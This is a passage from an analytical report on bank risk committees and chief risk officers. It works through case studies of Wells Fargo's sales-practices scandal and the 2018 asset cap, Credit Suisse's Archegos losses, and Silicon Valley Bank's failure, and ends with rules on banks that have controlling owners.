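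The Fed will also rely more on banks' own staff. Examiners should normally accept internal audit's confirmation that the bank has fixed a problem, unless they have found the audit function ineffective. They should not wait to see whether the fix lasts, but can issue a new demand if it does not. Comparisons of the same practice across the largest banks now require a senior official's approval. Such comparisons can show examiners that one bank's risk function is unusually weak.

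Under one provision, if a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts to fix it in a reasonable way, examiners will normally record an observation instead of making a formal demand. This could strengthen a CRO's position, because the CRO can tell the chief executive that looking for problems makes formal demands from the Fed less likely.

The principles also affect CAMELS, the older rating system for individual banks, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners should no longer give the management grade more weight than the others in a bank's overall rating. In its November 2025 notice, the Fed said it would consider broader changes to its rating systems, including more emphasis on material financial risks.

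Supporters of the change can also cite SVB. One commenter on the LFI proposal argued that SVB's supervisors had pursued many minor management issues while failing to deal with the bank's weaknesses in capital and liquidity. In September 2026, Bowman said the early findings of a report she had commissioned on SVB's failure supported her call for new reporting practices among Fed supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). She gave further testimony on supervision and regulation to the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December (Bowman, 2026).

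The SVB case does not settle the argument, because an examiner can waste time on trivial governance faults and also miss an important one. SVB's risk committee approved the removal of the bank's interest-rate hedges, which was a failure of governance as well as a financial risk.

### Ways to make committees serve the public

Wishnick thinks the Fed could do much more under its existing powers. It could require every charter to put the bank's soundness ahead of shareholders' interests when they conflict. It could make the committee approve risk limits and how the bank enforces them, and review dividend policy to check that the bank can afford the payments. It could also require the committee's risk expert to show experience of keeping a bank sound and a record of following a professional code that includes a duty to the public.

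On pay, Wishnick draws on proposals for bank executives. One would pay them in shares they could not sell until a few years after leaving. Another would include subordinated debt in their pay, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. At a bank close to insolvency, like the one in the earlier example that owed 98 against assets of 100, someone holding the locked-up shares would still gain on average from the bet. Someone paid in subordinated debt would gain little if the bet won and could lose everything if it failed, so they would have good reason to vote against it.

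Wishnick would also have the Fed act against directors who knowingly approve gambles for resurrection, and say publicly that the gamble itself was wrong. The threat of liability could deter some board candidates and strain relations between directors and managers. New duties for the Fed would also take up its limited staff time and could draw it into political disputes about its independence and its power over corporate governance. Wishnick therefore presents these ideas as options without recommending a particular combination.

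Two other law professors propose changing who sits on the board, which would require an act of Congress. Under Saule Omarova's "golden share" proposal, as Wishnick describes it, a publicly chosen director would observe the risk committee in normal times and take control of certain decisions when signs of trouble appeared. Hilary Allen would add a group of public directors. Regulators set a loose precedent when they appointed the boards of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after the government rescued them in 2008.

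Public directors would address the conflict of interest more directly than new charter language, because shareholders would not choose them. Omarova's version would leave most decisions to the bank while it was healthy, but somebody would have to recognise trouble early enough to use the extra powers. Allen's would give the public a say before trouble began, but it would involve the government in ordinary business decisions. A government that chose directors could also use them for other purposes, such as pressing a bank to lend to favoured industries.

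## Case report on Wells Fargo and the 2018 asset cap

Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer (CRO) and a board risk committee while its branch staff opened large numbers of accounts customers had not asked for. Its risk function had also earned the highest score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. But the CRO had no authority over the risk staff in the division where the misconduct happened, and the directors did not learn its full scale until regulators made it public in September 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance, which took more than seven years.

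### Sales targets in the branches

Wells Fargo's branch division, the Community Bank, relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Its leaders raised sales targets almost every year and called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with a law firm. The division ranked its managers against one another every day. In Los Angeles, some managers had to run between two lines of costumed colleagues and write their sales on a whiteboard.

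The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted cheating mostly blamed pressure from their managers rather than the bonuses.

The bank also tracked whether customers put money into their new accounts, so some employees faked these deposits too, by transferring money from an account the customer already had or briefly depositing their own. Consultants later identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts from 2011 to 2015 that employees may have opened without permission and funded in this way. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* put the total at up to 2.1 million unauthorised accounts. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to settle the investigations.

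Removing all the suspect accounts, along with every account that customers never funded, would have lowered the bank's main cross-selling measure by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from a level of about 6. Shareholders therefore gained almost nothing from the misconduct and stood to lose a great deal if customers stopped trusting the bank, so even directors loyal only to shareholders had strong reason to stop it.

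### Who the risk officers worked for

Wells Fargo told the heads of its businesses to "run it like you own it", and each business had its own risk staff. Claudia Russ Anderson, the senior risk officer in the Community Bank, reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt. She also had a weaker, "dotted-line" relationship with the bank's head of operational risk and, from autumn 2013, with the CRO, Michael Loughlin.

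Loughlin could take problems to the chief executive and the board, which is the access Regulation YY requires. But he depended on Russ Anderson for information about the branches, and he could not order the division to change anything. The independent directors described him as "essentially confined to attempting to cajole and persuade" its leaders.

Tolstedt kept close control of information. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin that the sales targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt found out and told Stevens to stop talking to him. Russ Anderson challenged the wording of reports to the board's audit committee and complained to the head of corporate security that he was making the problem sound worse than it was.

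The other control functions did not make up for this. In December 2013 internal audit rated the division's system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective" because the bank was catching and firing offenders. The auditors did not ask why there were so many. An internal investigator had asked that question in 2004, when annual cases were projected to reach 680, up from 63 in 2000. The investigator blamed employees' fear of missing their sales targets and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets. The chief auditor received this memo, but the independent directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

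Wells Fargo had all three lines of defence, but each left it to others to deal with the cause of the problem. The risk staff closest to the branches worked for the executive whose targets were causing the misconduct, the central risk function deferred to her, and the auditors tested whether procedures worked as designed.

### What the CRO and the risk committee knew

| Year | The CRO | The risk committee |
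|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Has held the title since 2010 | Begins work, with the chairs of the board's other committees as members |
| 2012 | Hears about unrealistic targets from Stevens and about sales pressure from two other managers; questions the division and gets an evasive presentation | Hears nothing about sales practices |
| 2013 | Learns in October that the bank has fired staff in Los Angeles; decides to alert the board | Receives a 402-page consultants' report that mentions sales risks without describing the misconduct |
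| 2014 | Hears in April that the division fired about 1,000 people for sales misconduct in 2013; becomes more optimistic by the end of the year | Sees sales practices listed as a "High" risk for the first time in February; receives assurances that things are improving |
| 2015 | Advises in February against cutting executives' pay over the issue; later sets up a team to oversee sales practices | Sees the risk lowered to "Medium" in February; hears in May of 230 firings and suspects that Tolstedt is minimising the problem |
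| 2016 | Takes control of 4,100 risk staff who had reported to the businesses | Learns in September that the bank has fired about 5,300 people since 2011 |

The board first saw sales practices on its list of major risks a few months after a Los Angeles newspaper exposed them. Loughlin, the chief risk officer, had been worried about them since at least 2012, and he wrote in his self-assessment for 2013, "I should have pushed harder."

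In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, the risk committee asked how many people the Community Bank had fired for sales misconduct. Management's draft answer was about 1 percent of the branch workforce in each of the previous two years. On a conference call before the meeting, the staff preparing the presentation deleted that figure. The independent directors thought the most likely explanation was that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued the figure was unreliable. The committee instead heard that one investigation had led to 230 firings. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 departures over sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

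Loughlin was on holiday when this happened, but he had known about the figure of roughly 1,000 for over a year. The directors recalled the 230 as the first they had heard of large-scale firings. So an important number that Loughlin knew did not reach the board, even though as CRO he had direct access to it. Unlike the other directors, John Stumpf, the chief executive and board chair, had known since late 2013 that the division was firing about 1 percent of its staff each year. He took this to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly.

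Bad information only partly explains why the directors were slow to act. By October 2015 they had serious doubts about Tolstedt. In December the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, and the chair of the risk committee, Enrique Hernandez, told Stumpf that she could no longer lead the division effectively. In February 2016 several directors on the committee that set executives' pay objected to treating her like the other senior executives, but they gave way when Stumpf insisted. She stayed in her post until the end of July.

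This account comes from people with an interest in the outcome. The California State Assembly noted that Hernandez was one of the four directors who oversaw the investigation. The bank published the findings two weeks before its annual meeting, while the shareholder adviser ISS was urging votes against 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Directors in that position would naturally stress that managers had misled them. Still, emails support the story of the deleted figure, and the directors admitted that they should have centralised the risk staff sooner, demanded detailed plans and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

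### What the Federal Reserve ordered

On 2 February 2018, the Fed sent every director a letter saying that the board had not met the Fed's expectations during the misconduct. It sent separate letters to Stumpf and Sanger about their own performance. The bank agreed to replace four directors, three of them by April, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The bank had already elected six new independent directors in 2017.

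The main sanction was a limit on total assets. Under the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), the bank could not exceed the size it had reached at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, measured as an average over two quarters. It could still take deposits and make loans as long as it stayed below that total. To have the limit removed, it had to do four things:

- submit a plan, within 60 days, for the board to oversee senior managers better and hold them accountable
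- submit a second plan, by the same deadline, for managing compliance and operational risk across the whole firm
- carry out both plans once the Fed had accepted them
- pass a review by outside experts, to the Fed's satisfaction.

The first plan had to give the risk function enough "stature, authority, and resources" and make the staff who oversaw compliance and operational risk independent of the businesses, with their own reporting lines to both the CRO and the board. This addressed the weakness in the Community Bank, where a risk officer's main loyalty was to the head of the business. Regulation YY specifies reporting lines for the CRO but not for a division's risk officers.

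The Fed made every director sign the order and required the board or one of its committees to send the Fed quarterly progress reports. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the outside review, which the bank missed by years.

### Why a growth limit can do more than a fine

Wells Fargo's 2016 penalties of $185 million were less than 1 percent of its annual profit. In April 2018 the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau imposed another $1 billion, and Wells Fargo (2018) still reported a profit of $4.7 billion for the quarter. Once a bank has paid a fine, it owes nothing more on it, whether or not the directors fix the problem.

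At first the growth limit looked cheaper than the $1 billion penalty. The bank expected the limit to reduce 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, or 1.5 to 1.9 percent of its 2017 profit, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. But the limit would cost it money every year until the Fed was satisfied, and the cost would probably rise as the bank fell further behind the size it could have reached.

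If the bank had grown by 4 percent a year without the cap, it would have had about $2.57 trillion in assets after seven years, some $620 billion above the limit. At a 1 percent annual return on those extra assets, roughly its overall rate in 2017, it would have earned about $6 billion more profit in the seventh year alone. This calculation shows only how quickly the cost can build up, because the true cost depends on how fast the bank would have grown and how well it used the assets it was allowed to hold.

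A growth limit also changes what directors owe their shareholders. Before 2018, a director could regard better compliance as reducing profits, but under the limit it was the only way for the bank to grow, and investors wanted growth. Kerber (2018) reported in *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo* that the order came just as investors were hoping for higher revenue. The Fed had made shareholders bear the cost of weak risk management, so it did not need directors to put the public ahead of them.

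The asset cap did nothing directly to stop the original misconduct, because opening a fake account uses almost no assets. It limited the bank's size but not its riskiness, so a bank under such a cap could replace safe assets with riskier, more profitable ones. Wells Fargo planned to reduce corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for growth in its main businesses, which could inconvenience customers who had done nothing wrong. A growth limit will also have little effect on a company whose owners do not want it to grow.

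The asset cap was also slow to work. In March 2020, two years into the order, the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the board had let management send regulators inadequate plans and had failed to hold it accountable. The board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, and another director, James Quigley, resigned within days. Both had signed the 2018 order, but neither their signatures nor the growing financial cost had produced acceptable plans by then.

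### The cases against individual executives

The bank's board penalised executives before regulators did. By April 2017 it had cancelled, reduced or reclaimed more than $180 million in pay. Stumpf lost about $69 million and Tolstedt about $66 million. Loughlin and seven other senior executives lost their 2016 bonuses and up to half of an earlier share award. The board also dismissed Russ Anderson and three other Community Bank executives.

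The OCC began its cases against eleven former executives in January 2020. That month, Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a ban from banking, and Loughlin settled for $1.25 million. In 2023, Tolstedt agreed to pay $17 million and accept a ban, and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

The risk and audit officers who fought the charges ended up paying far less than the OCC had first ordered.

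| Executive | OCC decision, January 2025 | Outcome later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, Community Bank risk officer | $10 million and a ban from banking | No fine |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The OCC (2025) had found that Russ Anderson failed to challenge the sales incentives, did not escalate obvious risks and obstructed its examination of the bank. She appealed, and in October 2025 the agency dropped both the fine and the ban, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025). An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency had still restricted her from working in banking and that she had lost millions of dollars in pay. The two auditors settled in April without admitting the allegations. In Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove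 elusive* (2025), McLinko's lawyer argued that the OCC had backed down once it had to make its case in federal court.

These outcomes give a risk officer less reason to report a powerful boss. The boss can end the officer's career within weeks, while a regulator's penalty may come nine years later and then be dropped on appeal. Lost pay and years of litigation are still serious consequences, but it was the bank's own board that took away the pay, and it acted only after the scandal was public.

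### How the bank got the limit lifted

The Fed removed the growth limit on 3 June 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had examined the bank's improvements and the outside experts' assessments, and had made its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management. In a statement, Governor Michael Barr credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" (RegReport, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

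It is hard to say how much of the improvement the limit caused. One of the most important structural changes came before it, in 2016, when the bank moved 4,100 risk staff from the businesses to the central risk function. It planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Also before the limit, the bank abolished the sales targets and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. It was under orders from other regulators too, and in 2019 it hired a chief executive from outside, Charlie Scharf. Given all this, the bank might have reformed without the limit, though perhaps not as thoroughly.

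The case gives firmer evidence about the period before 2016. It shows that a risk committee, a CRO and direct board access do not guarantee that directors will hear about a serious problem or act on it promptly. A single case can't show how often these safeguards fail, because successes, such as a CRO quietly persuading a division to lower its targets, are not investigated in the same detail.

After a second outside review, the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order on 5 March 2026. By then Wells Fargo had about $2.1 trillion in assets, roughly 8 percent above the old limit. In September the bank named Scott Powell, whom Scharf had hired to help fix its regulatory problems, as its next CRO (Wack, 2026, *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase*).

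## Case reports on Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, and both had risk committees under the Federal Reserve's rules. At each bank, staff measured a dangerous risk, found it over its limit and told a senior committee, but the bank did not reduce it in time. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, managers had kept the worst facts from the directors. Wishnick counts both the Credit Suisse and SVB cases as failures of the Fed's risk committee rules. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion. To help UBS buy Credit Suisse, the Swiss National Bank provided $100 billion in liquidity and the Swiss government agreed to bear up to $9 billion of losses.

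### Archegos and Credit Suisse

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's fortune. It bet on shares through swaps with several banks, including Credit Suisse. Under a swap, the bank paid Archegos any gain on a set of shares and collected any loss from it. The bank usually bought the shares itself to cover what it might owe, and Archegos put up a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse let Archegos cut the margin on its swaps to 7.5 percent. If Archegos stopped paying and the shares fell by more than that before the bank could sell them, the bank would bear the rest of the loss.

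Archegos defaulted in March 2021 after the prices of its largest holdings fell. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on Archegos, a client that had brought it less than $20 million of revenue the year before.

That July, a special committee of Credit Suisse's board published a report on the loss. The committee found no fraud, and found that the bank's own measurements had shown the danger. Credit Suisse had set a limit of $20 million on its potential exposure to Archegos, an estimate of what it could lose if the client defaulted. In the summer of 2020, this estimate passed $500 million. Archegos also broke a separate limit based on a simulated market crash, and managers and credit risk staff responded by judging Archegos against a milder scenario.

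Cost cutting and departures had also left the investment bank with fewer experienced risk staff. The unit within the business that monitored clients like Archegos had a new head, who came from sales and had previously looked after the Archegos account. Some junior staff raised concerns, but they had little chance of overruling the business.

Reports of the breaches reached the investment bank's Counterparty Oversight Committee, a group of senior business and risk managers. In September 2020 the committee wanted Archegos to post more margin. When it next discussed the client, in March 2021, the terms had not changed. In the weeks before the default, while Archegos was putting off talks about margin, Credit Suisse paid it about $2.4 billion because the shares Archegos had bet on had risen. The breaches were apparently not reported above the committee until days before the collapse.

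Wishnick blames the bank's American risk committee for allowing such reckless risk-taking, while the special committee mostly blamed managers in the business and the risk function. Archegos is also a poor example of directors favouring shareholders over the public, because Credit Suisse's shareholders bore the $5.5 billion loss and no sensible shareholder would have accepted that risk for $20 million a year.

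Credit Suisse penalised 23 people, dismissed nine of them and recovered about $70 million in pay. Its chief risk and compliance officer had already left. In July 2023 the Fed fined UBS, the new owner, $268.5 million for Credit Suisse's unsafe practices. On the same day the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, concluded that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law in its dealings with Archegos.

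FINMA reviewed its own record that December. Since 2018 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It asked for the power to fine banks and for a senior managers regime like Britain's.

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital funding grew rapidly, and put most of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began withdrawing cash. About 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as the bank seemed to be in trouble.

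The timeline draws mainly on two parts of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the *Executive Summary* and the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | The bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Exceeds its long-term interest-rate limit on and off | Rate its management satisfactory every year |
| November 2021 | Has passed $100 billion in average assets | Issue six findings on its liquidity |
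| February to April 2022 | Decides to replace its CRO, who stops work in April; starts removing interest-rate hedges; changes its deposit model | Conclude that the CRO lacks the experience for a large bank |
| May 2022 | Is still looking for a CRO | Tell the directors that their oversight is inadequate |
| July 2022 | Removes its remaining hedges; falls short in its own liquidity stress test | Accept that the 30-day shortfall is "operational" |
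| August 2022 | Has a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion | Lower its governance grade to Deficient-1 |
| October and November 2022 | Eases the assumptions in its stress test; gives the board its first substantive warning about deposits | Demand a better interest-rate model |
| December 2022 | Appoints a new CRO; pays its parent a $294 million dividend, as the FDIC alleges | Are still preparing an enforcement agreement |
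| 8 to 10 March 2023 | Announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales; loses $42 billion of deposits in a day | California's regulator closes the bank |

In January 2025, the FDIC sued 17 former SVB executives and directors. It alleges that they mismanaged the bond portfolio and let the bank pay a dividend when it was already in distress. If the FDIC is right about the dividend, directors let money leave an insured bank that needed it. JPMorgan's risk committee charter gives directors grounds to resist that kind of payment.

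### Changing the model instead of the risk

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect its income over the next year. The other, called the economic value of equity, estimated the effect on the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities, which captured longer-term losses. The board's risk appetite statement set a limit only on the income measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates. It therefore set no limit on the kind of loss that ruined the bank, a fall in economic value when rates rose.

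SVB did have limits on economic value, and in April 2022 it dealt with a breach by assuming that deposits would stay longer. For example, a bank might put $100 billion of deposits into bonds that lose 6 percent of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, but only while customers leave them there. If the bank assumes they will stay for about two years, the gain on deposits offsets $2 billion of the $6 billion loss, and its model shows a net loss of $4 billion. If it assumes four years, the model shows a net loss of $2 billion. With a limit of $3 billion, the longer assumption ends the breach even though the bank still owns the same bonds.

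SVB based its assumption that deposits would stay longer on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve found the change poorly supported, because many of the deposits were new and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. The bank was soon over the limit again. In October it also revised two liquidity assumptions, which reduced its estimated cash needs by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Similarly, Lehman had raised its limits and Credit Suisse had switched to a milder scenario. A limit therefore restrains a bank only if someone independent also controls how the bank measures the risk.

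The hedges would have gained value as rates rose. But SVB's managers expected rates to fall, and removing the hedges let them take a profit and protect future income against that fall. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) calls their complete removal a significant error. During 2022, unrealised losses on the bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity grew from about $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, almost as much as its $15.5 billion of capital. Delay at that point may have amounted to gambling for resurrection, but SVB removed the hedges earlier, when it still looked healthy and profitable.

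### What the risk committee knew

The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches in economic value. The Fed found no evidence that the full board knew about the breaches, although they had gone on for years. The committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021, according to the company's proxy statement. Regulation YY requires four meetings a year.

In a letter of 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator told the board that its risk committee had never met the CRO without other executives present and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. They also found that the board lacked members with experience of managing risk at large financial institutions, and that the committee did not press management hard enough on the limited and inconsistent reports it received. The CRO's direct access to the committee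 had therefore done little to give the committee an independent view.

The letter also found that SVB's rules did not specify who had to approve a plan for ending a breach of the board's risk appetite. Credit Suisse had a similar gap, since its committee asked for more margin but let months pass without getting it. At both banks, nothing happened automatically if the committee failed to decide. A rule that barred new trades with a client over its limit, or new bond purchases while the bank was over its interest-rate limit, would have limited the risk even if the committee did nothing. Managers could still have evaded such a rule by changing how the risk was measured.

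Others who might have warned SVB's directors did not do so clearly. Internal audit left the risk function out of its plans for 2020 and 2021. A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) found that the audit plan KPMG presented to the board in May 2022 did not list rising interest rates as a risk, although the Fed had already begun raising rates.

Directors also had reasons not to examine risks closely. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth.

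### Eight months without a CRO

SVB's CRO, Laura Izurieta, stopped doing the job in April 2022, and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December. Until then, a committee of senior risk officers ran the risk function, and many of them were new and still getting to know the bank. The Fed's review dates Izurieta's departure to April, while the company's proxy statement, as investingLive (2023) reported, dates it to October.

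The vacancy probably made matters worse, since the bank removed the last of its hedges and eased its stress test during those months. But it can't explain the original danger. SVB had been breaching its interest-rate limit since 2017, bought most of the bonds before 2022 and began removing hedges while Izurieta was still CRO. She had also failed to notice that a year-long programme to prepare the bank for the Fed's stricter standards was not working.

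Supervisors had helped cause the vacancy by concluding, as the bank did, that the CRO lacked the right experience. They could then have cited SVB for breaking Regulation YY, but decided not to because the bank was looking for a suitable replacement. That was understandable, since a hurried appointment might have produced another unsuitable CRO. But they could still have required temporary safeguards, such as a freeze on removing hedges or an outside review of changes to the bank's models. The Fed's review says the bank's wider problems were serious enough to justify an enforcement action with safeguards of this general kind.

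### The dispute over the lesson

Wishnick thinks SVB's risk committee behaved as one should expect when the Fed leaves such committees to serve shareholders. It tolerated breaches of important limits and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising rates. The bank's 2017 risk appetite statement lends this view some support, since it presented managing interest-rate risk as a way to reach a level of profit that enhances shareholder value. But SVB's shareholders were wiped out, and directors who understood the risk might have rejected it to protect them. The committee's inexperience explains its conduct at least as much as loyalty to shareholders does.

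Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the April 2023 review, which also put much of the blame on supervisors. The Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against SVB when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners saw the interest-rate breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised concerns only as advice or verbal observations. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Barr's review attributed the delays partly to a search for consensus and partly to the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

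Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, argues instead that supervisors paid attention to the wrong things. A witness had made a similar argument to the House Oversight Committee (2023) two months after SVB failed, comparing modern bank supervision to management consulting. *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026) said that a growing range of unfocused work had led examiners and the bank to overlook severe interest-rate and liquidity risks. In July, *Modernizing financial regulation* (Bowman, 2026) added that dozens of open findings at SVB had clearly not made supervision effective.

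Some of the best evidence for Bowman's view comes from the review Barr led. Supervisors considered a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022, but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first. The Federal Reserve OIG likewise found that supervisors of large banks tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes. It recommended that they balance this better with attention to financial indicators and future risks.

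But the same record is a reason for caution about Bowman's remedy, which includes the 2025 change to the Fed's ratings and a higher bar for formal demands. SVB's supervisors went easy on its weak governance because its profits were strong and the risks had not yet caused losses. They had also raised the interest-rate problem in non-binding observations, which Bowman wants examiners to use more. In 2021, when rates were near zero, an examiner would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. Better priorities would have helped, but supervisors also had to be willing to act before the losses appeared.

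### The new review

In early 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to re-examine the 2023 bank failures. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the aim is to find out why supervisors did not act promptly, not to assign blame. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* that in March Bowman described SVB's collapse as a failure of both supervision and bank management.

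Some analysts questioned whether the project would be independent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). In a July letter to the Fed's inspector general, a member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) suggested that the review might waste money because at least three government reviews had already covered the failure.

Bowman announced the review's first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). The review attributes SVB's failure to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Fed's supervisory staff, not to deregulation or social media (Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). It found that staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses (Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to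 Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026)). Bowman later said they had known for at least nine months before the bank failed (EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026)). In testimony the Fed published on 30 November, she cited the review again and described a restructuring of the Fed's supervision (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)).

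Despite the political argument, this review and Barr's both conclude that supervisors knew of serious problems and acted too slowly, and both criticise how the Fed made decisions. They disagree mainly about deregulation. Barr's review estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, and would have had to act differently. That is a good reason to think looser rules contributed, even if supervisors could have done much more with the powers they still had.

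### Why failures alone cannot show how often oversight works

Because investigators rarely report on oversight that worked, even a long list of failures gives little idea of how often committees act.

Public reports of bank disasters do not show how often risk committees act on the breaches they hear about. Suppose committees hear of 1,000 serious breaches in a year. If they force their banks to reduce the risk in 950 cases and tolerate the other 50, five of those 50 might end in disaster. If they force a reduction in only 500 cases, five of the 500 they tolerate might also end in disaster, because most breaches do no lasting harm. Either way, the public would read five reports about informed committees that did nothing.

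A single failure is also poor evidence about causes. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that it is hard to divide responsibility for SVB's failure among the bank's directors, the rules, the supervisors and an unusual combination of events. If interest rates had risen more slowly or depositors had been calmer, the same committee might have made the same decisions without attracting attention.

Archegos allows a slightly better comparison because several banks dealt with the same client. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley $911 million, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank avoided significant losses. All four had risk committees and CROs, so the presence of a committee and a CRO cannot explain why their losses differed. The differences probably depended more on how much margin each bank had demanded and how quickly it sold the related shares.

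The Fed could get much better evidence from the records risk committees already have to keep. Examiners could draw a random sample of limit breaches at both surviving and failed banks, and count how often the bank reduced the risk, raised the limit or changed the model.

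## Banks with a founder, family or other controlling owner

Many banks have a controlling owner: a founder, family, parent company or state with enough votes to choose the board. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse had no such owner. A controlling owner can replace a risk committee that refuses a deal, and so can get around any protection that depends on directors' consent, including the EU rule on dismissing a chief risk officer (CRO). European guidelines address this problem directly, but American rules mostly do not. Studies have produced conflicting findings on whether banks with powerful owners take more risk.

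### What American rules say about owners

Regulation YY (eCFR) sets three conditions for chairing a risk committee, which concern employment at the bank, family ties to its executives and the stock exchanges' independence standards. None mentions a controlling owner. The exchanges' standards don't automatically exclude one either, because under NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director.

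Suppose a founder with 60 percent of the votes retired as chief executive four years ago. The founder could chair the risk committee, as long as the board found no other material relationship with the bank. So could the founder's son, if no close relative had been an executive in the past three years. If the founder were still chief executive, neither could. The rule therefore constrains a family that runs a bank more than one that only owns it.

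The NYSE's independence test is stricter for people who work for a bank's parent company than for people who work for its founder. The NYSE treats a parent in the same consolidated group as part of the listed company, so a director who worked for the parent in the past three years is not independent. Someone who manages the founder's private investments might pass, because those investments are usually outside the group. The bank's board, which the founder chose, decides whether any other tie is material.

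The exchange also exempts "controlled companies", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. These companies don't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay, but they must disclose that they use the exemption. Nasdaq has a similar exemption. An owner can therefore fill most of the board with associates and let them decide what the CRO earns.

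Regulation YY has no such exemption. A controlled bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets still needs a risk committee with an independent chair, although the owner can give the other seats to allies. The rules for audit committees are stricter. A controlled company listed on the NYSE must have at least three audit committee members, all of them independent, and a separate SEC rule generally bars anyone who controls the company from serving on the committee. That SEC rule already existed when the Fed wrote Regulation YY, so the Fed could have applied the same test to risk committees.

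Banking law also restrains owners without relying on directors. Anyone seeking control of an American bank generally needs clearance from regulators first. Federal law caps most lending by a bank to its affiliates at 10 percent of the bank's capital for any one affiliate and 20 percent for all of them combined. A risk officer who finds a loan above those limits can tell the owner it is illegal, which is a much stronger objection than saying it is unwise.

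### What Basel and European guidelines add

The Basel Committee defines an independent director as one free of undue influence, including from owners. Directors owe their duties to the bank as a whole, regardless of who appointed them. But when a controlling shareholder picks the directors, the Committee suggests only that the board "may wish" to adopt special procedures or carry out periodic reviews, and a board full of the owner's friends is unlikely to do either.

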